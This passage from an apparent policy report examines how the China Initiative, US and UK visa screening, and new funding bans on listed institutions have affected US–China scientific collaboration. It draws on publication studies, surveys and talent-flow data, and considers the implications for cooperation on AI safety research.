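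However, private companies have always worked on nuclear technology alongside state laboratories. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* covers a private plan by GE Hitachi to enrich uranium with lasers, using a process from the company Silex Systems. It discusses whether a firm could keep the classified details secret from foreign governments for decades, and whether proof that the process was profitable would encourage other countries to develop it themselves. AI companies now face both problems, with far more people and products involved.

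AI differs most from nuclear weapons in how easily it can be copied. Someone who steals a bomb design still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make and can be counted. A trained AI model is a set of files, and anyone who obtains them needs only suitable computers to run the whole system. A security lapse during a joint project could therefore give away far more than a visit to Sarov ever did. Published methods also spread quickly, which helps when a technique is protective but makes a harmful one harder to contain.

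Verification also differs between nuclear tests and AI. Seismometers could detect a nuclear test without the testing country's cooperation because the explosion shook the ground. Training an AI model uses a lot of electricity and many specialised chips, but measuring these doesn't show what the model can do or whether its safeguards work. Outside experts would need some access to the model itself, which raises the same problem as PALs, where Washington was least willing to share the details that would have helped a rival most. How much this problem affects a particular kind of AI safety work depends on what that work reveals.

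The United States and China are also much closer in AI research than they once were in nuclear science. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that when the two countries began to cooperate after the political opening of the early 1970s, the United States was pre-eminent in every nuclear field and China was a latecomer "eager to learn". American scientists therefore have more to gain from contact now than they did then, and a Chinese partner is better placed to use any information that leaks.

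## The China Initiative, 2018 to 2022

As Chinese science caught up with American science, officials in Washington worried more about what Chinese partners could take back to China. In November 2018 Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against Chinese economic espionage. Thorp recalled in *The China Initiative must end* (2022) that Sessions named universities and research institutions among the espionage targets the programme would protect. The programme made cases connected with China a priority for prosecutors and the FBI but created no new crimes.

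### Espionage cases and disclosure cases

To win an espionage case, prosecutors had to show that someone had stolen secrets or tried to. They did so in the case of Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who tried to steal jet-engine technology from GE Aviation. A jury convicted him in November 2021, and a judge later sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

In most cases against academics, prosecutors alleged that a scientist had hidden a Chinese job, grant or recruitment contract while applying for American public money. They could prove this kind of fraud without showing that any technology had reached China.

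*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin et al., 2022) counts about 150 academic scientists whom the government openly investigated and two dozen whom it prosecuted, and says the programme mostly targeted academics of Chinese origin. That seems truer of the investigations than of the prosecutions, since MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases in all, including hacking and espionage (cited in *Building a Wall Around Science*, Flynn, Glennon et al., 2024).

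Several of the best-known academic cases ended without convictions. Prosecutors accused Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, of hiding a post at a Beijing university while he worked on grants from NASA, which the Wolf Amendment bars from bilateral work with China. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and the judge acquitted him in September 2021. Gang Chen, a former head of mechanical engineering at MIT, was arrested in January 2021 and then lost his laboratory and research group. Prosecutors dropped all the charges against him a year after his arrest.

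Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, faced up to 20 years in prison over an alleged undisclosed job in China, according to Physics Today's *Trade wars and other geopolitical tensions strain US–China scientific collaborations* (2019). A jury convicted him in April 2022, but the trial judge threw out most of the verdict and an appeals court overturned the rest in 2024.

In December 2021 a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of lying about his part in the Thousand Talents programme, through which China recruits scientists from abroad, and of hiding income from China. His sentence included six months of home confinement, but he spent almost no time in prison.

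The Justice Department closed the programme on 23 February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who led its National Security Division, said real security concerns had motivated it and his review had found no biased decisions. But he concluded that grouping cases under the name of one country had made people believe the department held anyone with ties to China to a different standard. He promised closer supervision of grant-fraud cases against academics. Xie and colleagues say the operations continued after the department dropped the name.

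Some members of Congress have since tried to revive the programme. In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to create a similar "CCP Initiative", named after the Chinese Communist Party, but the Senate did not take it up. In 2025 the House Appropriations Committee again called for the department to restore the original programme.

### The NIH investigations

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, ran its own inquiries alongside the prosecutions. On 20 August 2018 its director, Francis Collins, wrote to universities asking them to look into foreign influence and undisclosed foreign money. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) reports that by July 2021 the known cases covered 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and that 90% involved money from China or activities there. Some scientists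 lost their funding or their jobs, and a few faced criminal investigation.

Jia and colleagues studied how the inquiries affected research beyond those 214 people. They compared the papers that two groups of life scientists based in the United States published from 2015 to 2021. The first group was 35,140 scientists who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014. The second was 78,086 who had published with partners in other foreign countries in those years but with nobody in China up to 2018.

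Jia and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group with the change in the other. Comparing the two groups only after 2018 would not have been enough, because the scientists with Chinese partners had been more productive from the start, and neither would comparing one group before and after, because recent papers have had less time to collect citations.

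The averages they report are enough for a rough version of the calculation:

| | Citations to a year's papers, 2015–2018 | Citations to a year's papers, 2019–2021 | Share of earlier level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists with earlier Chinese partners | 383.8 | 147.4 | 38% |
| Scientists with other foreign partners | 114.0 | 47.9 | 42% |

If citations to the first group had held up as well as citations to the second, they would have averaged about 161 (42% of 383.8). The actual figure was 147, or about 9% fewer. Jia and colleagues' full model does the same thing for each scientist and year:

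log(1 + citations) = β × (ties to China × after 2018) + scientist effect + year effect + controls + error

The scientist effect removes anything that stays the same about a person, such as education. The year effect removes anything that affects everyone equally in a given year, including the age of the papers. The controls allow for differences in earlier output, NIH funding and Asian background. β is the extra change among scientists with Chinese partners after these adjustments. It was about −0.02 for the number of biomedical papers and −0.10 for citations to them, which means these scientists published about 2% fewer papers than expected and received about 10% fewer citations.

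The method assumes that the two groups would have followed the same path without the investigations. Their paths were similar before 2018 and separated in 2019, before the pandemic, which supports the assumption. Scientists with Chinese partners also lost more in fields that depended more on NIH money and in fields with more US–China work. China's pandemic border closures could explain the second pattern but would not obviously explain the first.

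Jia and colleagues can't tell whether the papers became weaker or whether other scientists became less willing to cite them. They found that losses were no larger at universities with publicly known investigations than elsewhere. This suggests that fear spread well beyond the universities that were investigated, but it also makes it harder to be sure that the NIH inquiries, rather than the general political climate, caused the losses.

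Their interviews with 12 scientists help explain how the damage may have happened. Two had lost NIH funding for several years, and one of them almost completely closed the laboratory. Others still had their grants but avoided new projects with China because a reporting mistake might lead to an investigation. Some had relied on Chinese laboratories and equipment, or had found graduate students through their partners there. Joint work with other countries did not make up for the loss.

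### Evidence that the chill began earlier

Flynn and colleagues studied all the sciences and engineering, including computing, and started their comparison in 2016, when hostility to China became prominent in the American presidential campaign. They used an algorithm to identify 45,177 researchers in the United States with ethnically Chinese names, and matched them with 228,139 other researchers by past output, career length and foreign contacts. Their data end in 2019, so the pandemic cannot have affected the results.

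After 2016, the researchers with Chinese names published about 8% fewer papers than the researchers they were matched with, and about 11% fewer in American journals. They were 10% more likely to stop publishing in a given year. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and its estimate of lost output has changed between versions. In the 2024 version, the estimate was up to 6%, according to Lim (2024) in Fortune.

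Because the decline began two years before the China Initiative, the programme cannot have caused all of it. But the government had already prosecuted scientists. In May 2015 agents arrested Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, for allegedly sending restricted technology to China. Prosecutors dropped the case four months later after finding that they had misread their evidence, but by 2019 his research group had shrunk from 15 people to three, Physics Today reported.

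Flynn and colleagues attribute most of the decline to perceived hostility. Output fell by about as much among researchers with no visible tie to China (no Chinese co-authors, grants, past addresses or citations of Chinese work). It fell somewhat less among people with Chinese surnames and non-Chinese first names, many of whom probably grew up in the United States. A ban on particular partners would not produce that pattern, but a shortage of Chinese graduate students might, if professors of Chinese descent relied on them more than other professors did.

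Such a shortage may have been developing. In a set of 129,223 online CVs, Flynn and colleagues found that ethnically Chinese students became 3.5 percentage points less likely to start a doctorate in the United States, a 15% drop from the average rate. The fall was larger among graduates of top universities. Many seem to have gone to other English-speaking countries instead. Researchers choose whether to post these CVs, and those who do tend to publish more, so the result may not hold for all students.

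Researchers in China fared better. Flynn and colleagues compared those who had relied heavily on American papers with those who had relied on British ones, and found no significant difference in later output. Chinese teams did cite less American work, especially the newest and most influential papers. These results suggest that the United States weakened its own research without measurably slowing China's, at least by 2019. Jia and colleagues found less one-sided effects in the years up to 2021, when the life-science fields with the largest losses also grew more slowly in both countries.

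The two studies disagree on another point. Jia and colleagues found that after 2018, among scientists without Chinese partners, citations to Asian scientists rose by about 9% relative to citations to others. This would be unexpected if researchers of Chinese descent were losing ground regardless of their ties to China. The results may differ because "Asian" includes people of Indian, Korean and other backgrounds, or because Jia and colleagues looked only at established life scientists. Still, the disagreement makes the wider ethnic effect less certain than the effect on people who had worked with China.

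### What scientists of Chinese descent reported

Xie and colleagues asked scientists directly. Between December 2021 and March 2022 they surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities on behalf of the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to Chen's arrest. They found that:

- 42% were afraid to conduct research in the United States
- 65% worried about working with China
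- 61% had thought about leaving the country
- 45% of those who had held federal grants had considered avoiding them in future.

The most quoted figure, that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, combines 51% who felt unsafe with 21% who were unsure.

The forum distributed the survey through its members and Chinese-American professional associations, and the response rate is unknown. Xie and colleagues warn that the figures may exaggerate the harm, because people affected by the programme were probably more likely to answer. The survey also had no comparison group. A 2021 survey by the University of Arizona and the Committee of 100, a Chinese-American organisation, included both Chinese scientists and others. Flynn and colleagues report that about 51% of the Chinese scientists feared government surveillance, compared with about 12% of the others. But under 7% of the people invited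 to that survey responded.

Universities seem to have changed their message quickly. In Xie and colleagues' survey, 80% of those who answered the question said their university had encouraged work with China before 2018, and only 3.4% said it still did.

Xie and colleagues also used publication records to count scientists with Chinese surnames who began their careers in the United States and later moved to China. In engineering and computer science, the number rose from 77 in 2010 to 196 in 2018 and 298 in 2021. Departures were already growing by about 12% a year before the China Initiative, and the rate rose modestly to about 15% a year after it began. Chinese universities were offering returning scientists more money and prestige over the same period.

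### How much of this concerns AI

Jia and colleagues' results come from the life sciences. Flynn and colleagues included computing, but their main results give no separate estimate for it. The best figures for fields close to AI come from Xie and colleagues' survey, in which engineers and computer scientists made up 35% of respondents. This group's odds of being afraid to do research were about twice those of mathematicians and physical scientists with similar careers. They were also more likely to consider avoiding federal grants, and their greater fear accounted for most of that difference.

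At least one prominent AI researcher, Song-Chun Zhu, left the United States for China in this period. He had led a centre for computer vision and learning at the University of California, Los Angeles, and became dean of an AI institute at Peking University. Xie and colleagues describe a widely shared article on Chinese social media that thanked Donald Trump for sending Zhu back. The article is evidence of how people in China saw the move, but it doesn't establish why Zhu returned.

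The evidence for more recent years is mostly testimony. In April 2026 Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that he had seen "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries, and that people worried even about giving a talk at a Chinese university. An unnamed computer science professor at a leading public university said everyone tended to overreact to stay safe. He also said his department now struggled to find any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University.

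Ren can describe only the people he knows, and data up to 2024 still showed China as America's strongest AI partner. But counts of joint papers don't measure what is lost when researchers are afraid to give talks. A talk transfers no money or equipment, and it is one of the easiest ways for an AI safety researcher to learn what people in the other country are working on. Chinese researchers are holding back too, and according to the Quincy Institute, many now see American partnerships as a possible threat to their careers.

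None of these studies measured AI safety research separately. But if researchers fear being investigated for their background or contacts rather than their subject, exempting safety work from new rules might do little to revive collaboration on it. A researcher who avoids all Chinese colleagues would have to believe that investigators would respect the exemption before working with them again.

### The case for the investigations, and the reply

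Defenders of the investigations argued that funders needed full disclosure. Rebecca Keiser, who then led the National Science Foundation's international office, told Physics Today that an agency needs to know whether applicants have time for the work they propose. She said American researchers had been asked in some Chinese contracts to hide the job from their main employer, or to hand over data and ideas before publication.

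Betty Tsang, a physicist at Michigan State University, once turned down an offer of a well-equipped laboratory in China for three months a year. The contract would have given the Chinese institution all the intellectual property she produced during its term, even though she would have done most of her work in Michigan. A funder would have good reason to want to know about anyone who accepted such terms.

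Another argument for the initiative was deterrence. In February 2018 the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, warned that China was using university staff to collect information and that universities were naive about it. A prosecution can discourage many people who never appear in court, so the number of convictions is a poor measure of success. If a scientist gave up a secret Chinese salary after Lieber's conviction, the programme had worked as its supporters intended, but the same decision could appear as lost output in Jia and colleagues' data. CSIS, a Washington think tank, accepts that reducing China's access to American research may be desirable whatever the wider effects, but says policymakers should understand them.

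Critics did not deny that some scientists had broken the rules. David Gross, a Nobel laureate and then president of the American Physical Society, said that nobody knew the scale of the problem and that a couple of offenders among thousands would not justify the harm to research. Thorp, editor-in-chief of the Science journals, wrote that investigators had found very little evidence of trade secrets reaching China. Deterring concealment also cannot explain why researchers with no visible Chinese ties published less.

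Institutions added to the chilling effect by going further than the rules required. One scientist with Energy Department funding told Physics Today that his employer refused to let him give talks in China to avoid having to ask the department for approval. A manager at Los Alamos said that hiring managers there often avoided Chinese candidates, although the written requirements had not changed.

Critics and defenders of the initiative were closer on disclosure itself. Tobin Smith of the Association of American Universities wanted agencies to make their rules clear and consistent across agencies. In Xie and colleagues' survey, 84% of respondents who meant to avoid federal grants feared legal liability for mistakes on forms, while 66% feared that their Chinese contacts would bring suspicion. Letting scientists correct honest mistakes without risking prosecution could ease much of the fear of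 liability, and funders would still learn about foreign jobs and money.

Monica Bertagnolli, who became director of NIH in 2023, acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian American and Asian colleagues, according to *Pandora's Box*. She said the agency was working with universities on guidelines to repair the relationship, though some scientists thought that did not go far enough.

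## Visa limits and rules on foreign researchers

The China Initiative affected scientists who already worked in the United States, while visa rules determine who can enter the country to start a doctorate, take a job or give a talk. Since 2020 the American government has added one visa rule aimed at Chinese graduate students and several that apply regardless of any link to China.

### Chinese students and military-civil fusion

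In May 2020 President Trump signed Proclamation 10043, which bars Chinese citizens from entering the United States for graduate study or research if they take money from, or have ever studied or worked at, an organisation that supports China's policy of "military-civil fusion". Under this policy, China uses civilian universities and companies to strengthen its armed forces. The proclamation exempts undergraduates and people in fields that officials judge to be of no use to the policy, but AI is unlikely to be one of those fields.

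The government has never published a list of the organisations, but universities infer from past refusals that it includes the "Seven Sons of National Defence", seven Chinese universities with close ties to the defence industry. A consular officer can refuse a visa to a graduate of one of these universities without alleging anything about the graduate's own conduct.

The State Department revoked more than 1,000 visas under the proclamation by September 2020 and refused nearly 2,000 applicants in the 2021 fiscal year. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimated in 2021 that the rule would keep out 3,000 to 5,000 new graduate students a year. Refusals may be lower than that estimate partly because the pandemic cut travel and partly because students who expect a refusal don't apply. President Biden left the proclamation in place, and in September 2026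 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* still cited it as a reason fewer Chinese graduate students reach the United States.

On 28 May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. Within weeks, Trump said Chinese students were welcome. The State Department later reported revoking 8,000 student visas since the start of Trump's second term, according to Mondaq's *The Current Immigration Reality For Academic Institutions*. That total covers all nationalities, so it doesn't show how many Chinese students lost their visas because of Rubio's announcement.

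The number of US student visas issued to Chinese students fell by 34%, from 61,000 between May and August 2024 to about 40,000 in the same months of 2025, according to *美拒發簽證10年新高華留學生大減34% 官媒抨國安為名搞限制* (2026), a report by Hong Kong's Sing Tao Headline. Visas for Indian students fell by 62%, even though Rubio's threat did not concern Indians. So much of the Chinese decline probably came from measures that affected everyone, such as the State Department's pause in student visa interviews that spring.

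### Work visas, fixed stays and travel bans

American employers use the H-1B visa to hire foreign specialists, and used to pay about $2,000 to $5,000 in fees for each one. In September 2025 Trump imposed a one-time charge of $100,000 on new applications for people living abroad. He exempted foreigners already in the country on student visas, who make up a large share of new H-1B workers. An AI company could therefore still hire a Chinese graduate of an American university at the old price, but would have to pay the $100,000 charge to hire the same person from a laboratory in Beijing or London.

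A court in Washington upheld the $100,000 H-1B fee in December 2025, but on 8 June 2026 a court in Massachusetts struck it down as a tax the president had no power to impose. On 24 July an appeals court refused to restore the fee while the government appealed (National Law Review, *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government's Appeal Proceeds*, 2026). Trump extended the order for another year in September, though the government still could not collect the money (Hindustan Times, *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle*). In August the government had also proposed a separate $103,265 fee that would cover first-time applicants already in the United States. That would end the exemption for foreign students, which probably matters most to American AI laboratories.

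Very few employers have paid the $100,000 visa fee, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Halts Trump Visa Restrictions as Appeals Court Rejects Bid*. The White House says applications through consulates fell by nearly 97%. If that is right, the fee worked mostly by stopping employers from applying.

The US government planned to admit most foreign students and exchange visitors for a fixed period, generally four years, from 15 September 2026, according to Truthout's *Trump Administration Is Reviving a Visa Rule That Could Disrupt Higher Education*. Until then, they could stay for as long as they were enrolled. A science doctorate often takes five to seven years, so many doctoral students would have to ask the immigration service for more time before they finished. The administration said it aimed to combat visa fraud and strengthen national security, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US to toughen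 up visa regulations for Chinese journalists, foreign students*.

Travel bans apply to researchers by nationality, whatever they work on. Since 1 January 2026 the United States has fully or partly suspended visas for citizens of 39 countries, according to NDTV Profit's *US Tightens Borders In 2026*. China is not among them. Iranians can get almost no visas, and the partial bans stop most Nigerians from coming as students, exchange visitors or short-term visitors. The bans can therefore prevent researchers from these countries from doing a doctorate or attending a conference in the United States. Officials can make exceptions in the national interest.

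### Britain's project-by-project check

Britain screens foreign researchers through the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), which dates from 2007. Foreign postgraduates in sensitive subjects, including computer science and AI, need a certificate from the Foreign Office before they can apply for a visa. Since 2021, visiting and employed researchers have needed one too. Applicants describe what they intend to study, where they have worked and who funds them. Officials then judge whether the knowledge could help someone develop weapons of mass destruction or advanced conventional military technology.

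ATAS applies to citizens of most countries but exempts those of the European Union, the United States, Japan and several other allies. In principle it allows finer decisions than Proclamation 10043, because an official reads about the project and can distinguish a study of how chatbots mislead people from one on guiding drones. Even so, the number of people the Foreign Office turned down rose from 13 in 2016 to 128 in 2020 and 1,104 in 2022, the Guardian reported in 2023. Part of the rise came from extending the scheme to conventional military technology in 2020 and to researchers in 2021.

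Both countries keep their reasons largely secret, so outsiders can't tell how often British officials are right. But exempting AI safety research from screening would be easier under ATAS, because applicants already have to describe their work.

### The reported limits at NIST

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal research agency, houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the US government. In February 2026 Boulder Reporting Lab, a Colorado news site, reported that NIST was limiting foreign graduate students and postdoctoral researchers to stays of three years. Its unnamed sources said the acting director, Craig Burkhardt, would have to approve every agreement personally. NIST would review researchers from "high risk" countries, including China, Russia, Venezuela and Iran, by 31 March, and those from close allies by the end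 of the year. Laboratory heads would have to show that no qualified American was available.

A government official estimated that about 500 of the nearly 6,000 people at NIST were foreign guest researchers, and that at least half of those were students or postdocs. One scientist said the three-year cap effectively banned doctoral students from every foreign country, because none could finish in that time.

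NIST did not confirm any of this at the time. On 19 February the House Science Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to Burkhardt about a "rumored policy change". Their staff had sent questions on 28 January, before the news report, and had received no answer. The letter shows that word of the limits had reached Congress from several sources, but its details come from the news report. The University of Colorado Boulder, which has many students working in NIST laboratories, said it had received no notice of any change. NIST does not appear to have publicly confirmed, changed or dropped the limits by early October 2026.

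The effect on AI safety is just as unclear. The scientists quoted in the report mostly worked on quantum physics, and nobody identified a researcher whom the AI testing centre had lost. Still, foreign researchers who do not know whether a director will approve their next contract have good reason to accept another offer, and one source said that the foreign members of her group were all planning to leave.

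### Where Chinese-trained AI researchers work

The best recent figures on researchers' movement come from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which traced more than 10,000 researchers with papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. Carnegie counts researchers as Chinese in origin if they earned their first degree in China, whatever passport they hold, and compares the 2025 results with a smaller sample from 2022.

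| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Authors working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Authors with a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Chinese-trained authors working in China | 57% | 69% |
| Chinese-trained authors in the US for each US-trained author in China | 46 | 30 |

The New York Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) brought attention to the final row in October 2026. *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, treated the row as a ratio of moves between the two countries. But the row counts where people were in 2025, so someone who had moved 20 years earlier counts as much as someone who had just arrived.

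The ratio also depends on how many researchers each country trains. Of the sampled authors, 57% had a Chinese first degree and 13% had an American one, so the ratio would be about 4.4 to 1 even if people from both countries were equally likely to work in the other. After adjusting for this by dividing 30 by 4.4, a Chinese-trained researcher is about seven times as likely to work in the United States as an American-trained one is to work in China. So few Americans work in China that a handful more or fewer in the smaller 2022 sample could also have changed that year's ratio considerably.

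The share of Chinese-trained NeurIPS authors working outside China fell from 43% in 2022 to 31% in 2025. Those working abroad went from about 20% of all authors to about 18%, but the conference accepted roughly twice as many papers in 2025, so their number almost certainly rose. AI research in China grew even faster. The Carnegie study attributes the higher share staying in China to better jobs there and tighter American visas, but its data can't separate the two effects. IANS adds that the newest visa limits may not show in the figures yet.

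The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) followed up on a sample of NeurIPS 2019 authors to see whether Chinese researchers in the United States were going home. Of 100 who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still in the country in 2025, ten had returned to China and three had gone elsewhere, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Matt Sheehan, who led the work, called this "honestly quite surprising". However, all 100 had arrived before Proclamation 10043, so the results are not evidence about who can still enter the country.

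Newer graduates may be behaving differently. An analysis by The Economist, cited in The Business Times' *归国者*, found that among Chinese AI researchers with a foreign graduate degree, 12% had returned to China in 2019 and 28% in 2025. Three headhunters told the Financial Times in April 2026 that they had helped more than 30 AI researchers move from the United States to China in a year, compared with fewer than ten the year before. A South Korean newspaper article by 이, *구글 17년 연구자·오픈AI 핵심 인재도 중국으로… 中의 AI 인재 ‘귀환 가속’*, repeats that count and quotes a careers adviser at Tsinghua University who said the share of engineering graduates applying for American doctorates had dropped from about half before the pandemic to around 20%. The headhunters' total is small, and the adviser's figure is one person's estimate, but a fall in applications would take years to show up among conference authors.

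### A refused student and a refused speaker

Refusing a student visa prevents far more joint research than refusing a conference visa. A doctoral student spends years in a laboratory, and AlShebli and colleagues' figures suggest that many who later go home keep publishing with American researchers. In AI safety, the student would learn how a group tests a model for dangerous behaviour and which warning signs it takes seriously. Li Yaqi, who studies US–China AI governance in Singapore, said in CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) that as visa and security checks increase, "what stops moving is the tacit layer". She expects elite researchers to keep crossing borders while students and mid-career engineers find it harder.

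Keeping a foreign student out can also affect the student's supervisor. Zhang Kai, who studies cells, not AI, left Yale this year for the University of Science and Technology of China. The first Trump administration had kept out one of his doctoral students, and according to Mint's *China’s best and brightest tech talent is going back to China*, he saw this as one sign that the political environment was getting tougher. He also had other reasons for leaving, including the difficulty of leading ambitious projects as a Chinese researcher in the United States.

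A researcher who can't get a visa for a conference has usually already finished the work, so the paper still appears and a co-author can present it. But the researcher misses the questions after the talk and conversations in which two people discover that they are worried about the same failure in their models, and these losses are harder to count. Visa refusals do the most damage to people who don't yet have foreign contacts, since established researchers can arrange a call.

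Proclamation 10043 doesn't apply to visitor visas, so a graduate of a listed university may still be able to attend an American conference. But a visa officer can refuse the application for other reasons, or security checks can delay it until the conference is over. Even researchers with visas may be refused entry when they land. Sing Tao Headline reported that officers at American airports had questioned 20 Chinese scholars and turned them away. Some Chinese AI experts stay away because their own government advises against the trip.

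The best-known visa refusals at AI conferences came from ordinary immigration checks, not from security concerns or the rivalry with China. Canada refused visas to dozens of African researchers hoping to attend the 2018 NeurIPS conference in Montreal, many of them for a workshop run by the group Black in AI. It refused more than a dozen before the 2019 conference in Vancouver, in several cases because officials doubted that the applicants would go home afterwards. Some got their visas after the refusals were publicized. AI conferences could therefore still lose attendees even if the rivalry with China ended.

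Organisers have responded to visa problems by moving conferences or adding sites. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) chose Addis Ababa for 2020, partly because of visas, but the pandemic forced it online. ICLR met in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2023. In 2025 NeurIPS held its main meeting in San Diego and opened a second site in Mexico City, citing growing attendance and visa difficulties. NeurIPS also endorsed a separate meeting in Copenhagen where authors could present their accepted papers.

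A second conference site lets people present their work, but they may not meet the people they wanted to meet. Most researchers who live in the United States have little reason to go to Mexico City when the main programme is in San Diego, and foreign students there may hesitate to leave the country in case they can't return. Chinese citizens also generally need a visa for Mexico unless they already hold one for the United States or a few other countries. Holding the whole conference in a country that both American and Chinese safety researchers can enter would probably do more for contact between them than adding a site.

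### The security case for screening

Supporters of screening worry that what students learn will reach a foreign military. The US government justified Proclamation 10043 by saying that China uses some of its postgraduate students and researchers abroad to collect intellectual property. In 2020 prosecutors charged several visiting Chinese researchers with hiding military ties on their visa applications, and the Justice Department said more than 1,000 others with such ties then left the country. But the department dropped the charges against five of the accused in July 2021 and never published evidence of what the people who left had been doing.

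Some supporters want much broader restrictions. The Center for Immigration Studies, a think tank that favours less immigration, argues that America admits far more foreign students than its interests justify and that admitting fewer would strengthen national security. Representative Rich McCormick, a Republican from Georgia, told a hearing on quantum science that the United States risked "educating our competitors". One example in AI is Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and worked at Google and Meta before founding Moonshot AI, one of China's leading AI companies.

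But Yang built a commercial company, and a check for military ties isn't designed to catch people like him. To prevent careers like his, the United States would have to turn away promising Chinese students in general, and most of those it has admitted have stayed. Of the 100 researchers Sheehan followed, 87 remained in the United States and ten returned to China, so a ban broad enough to keep out those ten would also have deprived American laboratories of the 87 who stayed.

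The narrower rule is harder to judge because nobody outside government knows how many of the people it excludes would have done harm. Suppose it turns away 4,000 students in a year, and one in 100 would have passed on something damaging. It would then stop 40 leaks and exclude 3,960 people who posed no threat. A defender could reasonably accept those exclusions if the leaks concerned weapons, but they would be much harder to justify if most of the information was going to be published anyway. The government could help settle this by reporting, even in broad terms, how often it has individual evidence against applicants and how often it relies only on where they studied.

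There is also no public record of what happens to people who are refused visas. Some may go to other English-speaking countries, like the students in Flynn and colleagues' data, and still join Western research networks. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found that two universities in Singapore had risen into the top 20 institutions for AI talent since 2022. Others stay in China, where Peking University now ranks first on the same measure. As Chinese laboratories improve, a visa refusal holds back the refused researcher less, and an American safety group could have learned more from working alongside that researcher.

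## Bans on funding joint research with listed institutions

Unlike visa rules, funding rules can end joint research even when nobody needs to travel, because American university scientists depend heavily on public money. For years, American agencies judged foreign partnerships case by case and often let a project continue with safeguards. Since December 2024, Congress and the agencies have been replacing those judgements with bans on joint research involving any institution on certain lists.

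### How a Pentagon warning list became a funding ban

In January 2021, President Trump ordered agencies to protect publicly funded research from misappropriation while keeping it open. The Biden administration then had agencies collect more information from universities about foreign ties, according to Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities*. From June 2023, Pentagon officials checked the researchers on each proposal they wanted to fund against a table of risk factors, such as foreign money and links to listed institutions, and could ask for changes instead of refusing the grant.

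Among other things, they checked the Section 1286 list, which Congress ordered in the defence act for 2019. The grounds for listing an institution range from a history of espionage or military control to a serious risk of improper technology transfer.

Congress attached a ban to the list in Section 238 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025. The Pentagon may no longer award a university a grant or contract "for the specific purposes of conducting fundamental research" with an institution on the latest list, or with anyone who works there. An assistant secretary can waive the ban case by case if that serves national security (Mondaq, 2026). Section 215 of the following year's act extended the ban to fiscal year 2026 funds. The ban falls within the exception for statutes in NSDD-189, the 1985 directive on fundamental research.

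The Pentagon describes the ban more broadly than Congress wrote it. A note on the latest list, reproduced by Mondaq, extends the ban to any fundamental research that "involves" collaboration with a listed institution or uses its equipment. If an American team won a grant for its own project and later ran one experiment on a machine at a listed university, it would break the rule as the Pentagon describes it, even though joint research was not the grant's specific purpose. A university that wants more Pentagon money has good reason to follow the broader version.

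The House included the SAFE Research Act in its version of the 2026 defence bill. The act would have denied federal science funding to researchers who had worked in the previous five years with people tied to institutions in China and other rival states. Writing a paper together or supervising a student could have counted as working together. Hundreds of American academics objected, partly because the act would have punished researchers for contacts that were lawful when they took place. Congress dropped the proposal in December 2025.

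John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, tried again on 19 May 2026 with the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026). Its main clause would bar anyone from using a federal research award for joint research with an entity on a US restricted list. The Senate bill of the same name has the same clause. The new approach is narrower because it restricts only what a grant pays for and only work with named institutions, but it would cover every agency that funds research.

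The House sent Moolenaar's bill to its science committee. Bills not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and Democrats, who won the November elections, will then control both houses, as Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports. The defence act for fiscal year 2027 was also still a bill in mid-November. Congress has so far applied the Section 1286 ban to one year's funding at a time, so the ban's future depends partly on that act.

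The Pentagon has added more civilian universities to the list. *DOW Names 130 Foreign Institutions in Updated Tech Transfer Watch List* (Smith, 2026) reported the latest update in July 2026. Earlier that month, Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University were among five leading Chinese universities not on the restricted-party lists, according to a Taiwanese report, *美國家科學基金新規 可能大範圍衝擊中美學術合作* (United Daily News, 2026). Both are on the new list, a copy of which appears in the University of Pittsburgh's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, but Peking University and Zhejiang University are not.

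The Section 1286 list includes Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, but not the university as a whole. The centre studies AI governance and takes part in talks with American experts, so the list affects both laboratory science and a channel for discussing AI risks.

### The National Science Foundation's plan

Within weeks, the National Science Foundation (NSF) changed course, publishing draft grant rules in June 2026 that included a trial of case-by-case review. Under the trial, proposals that NSF might otherwise have sent back over security concerns could go through a risk mitigation process (University of Michigan, *NSF releases request for information regarding proposal and award policies and procedures*, 2026).

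On 8 July NSF announced a ban on funding projects that involve institutions the government had already restricted. In a letter to researchers, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* (NSF 26-022), the agency argued that safeguards were not sufficient for such projects. It also wanted to reduce paperwork by matching the Pentagon's approach. Quaggin (2026), in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*, described the change as a move from case-by-case approval to a full ban that also covers the institutions' employees.

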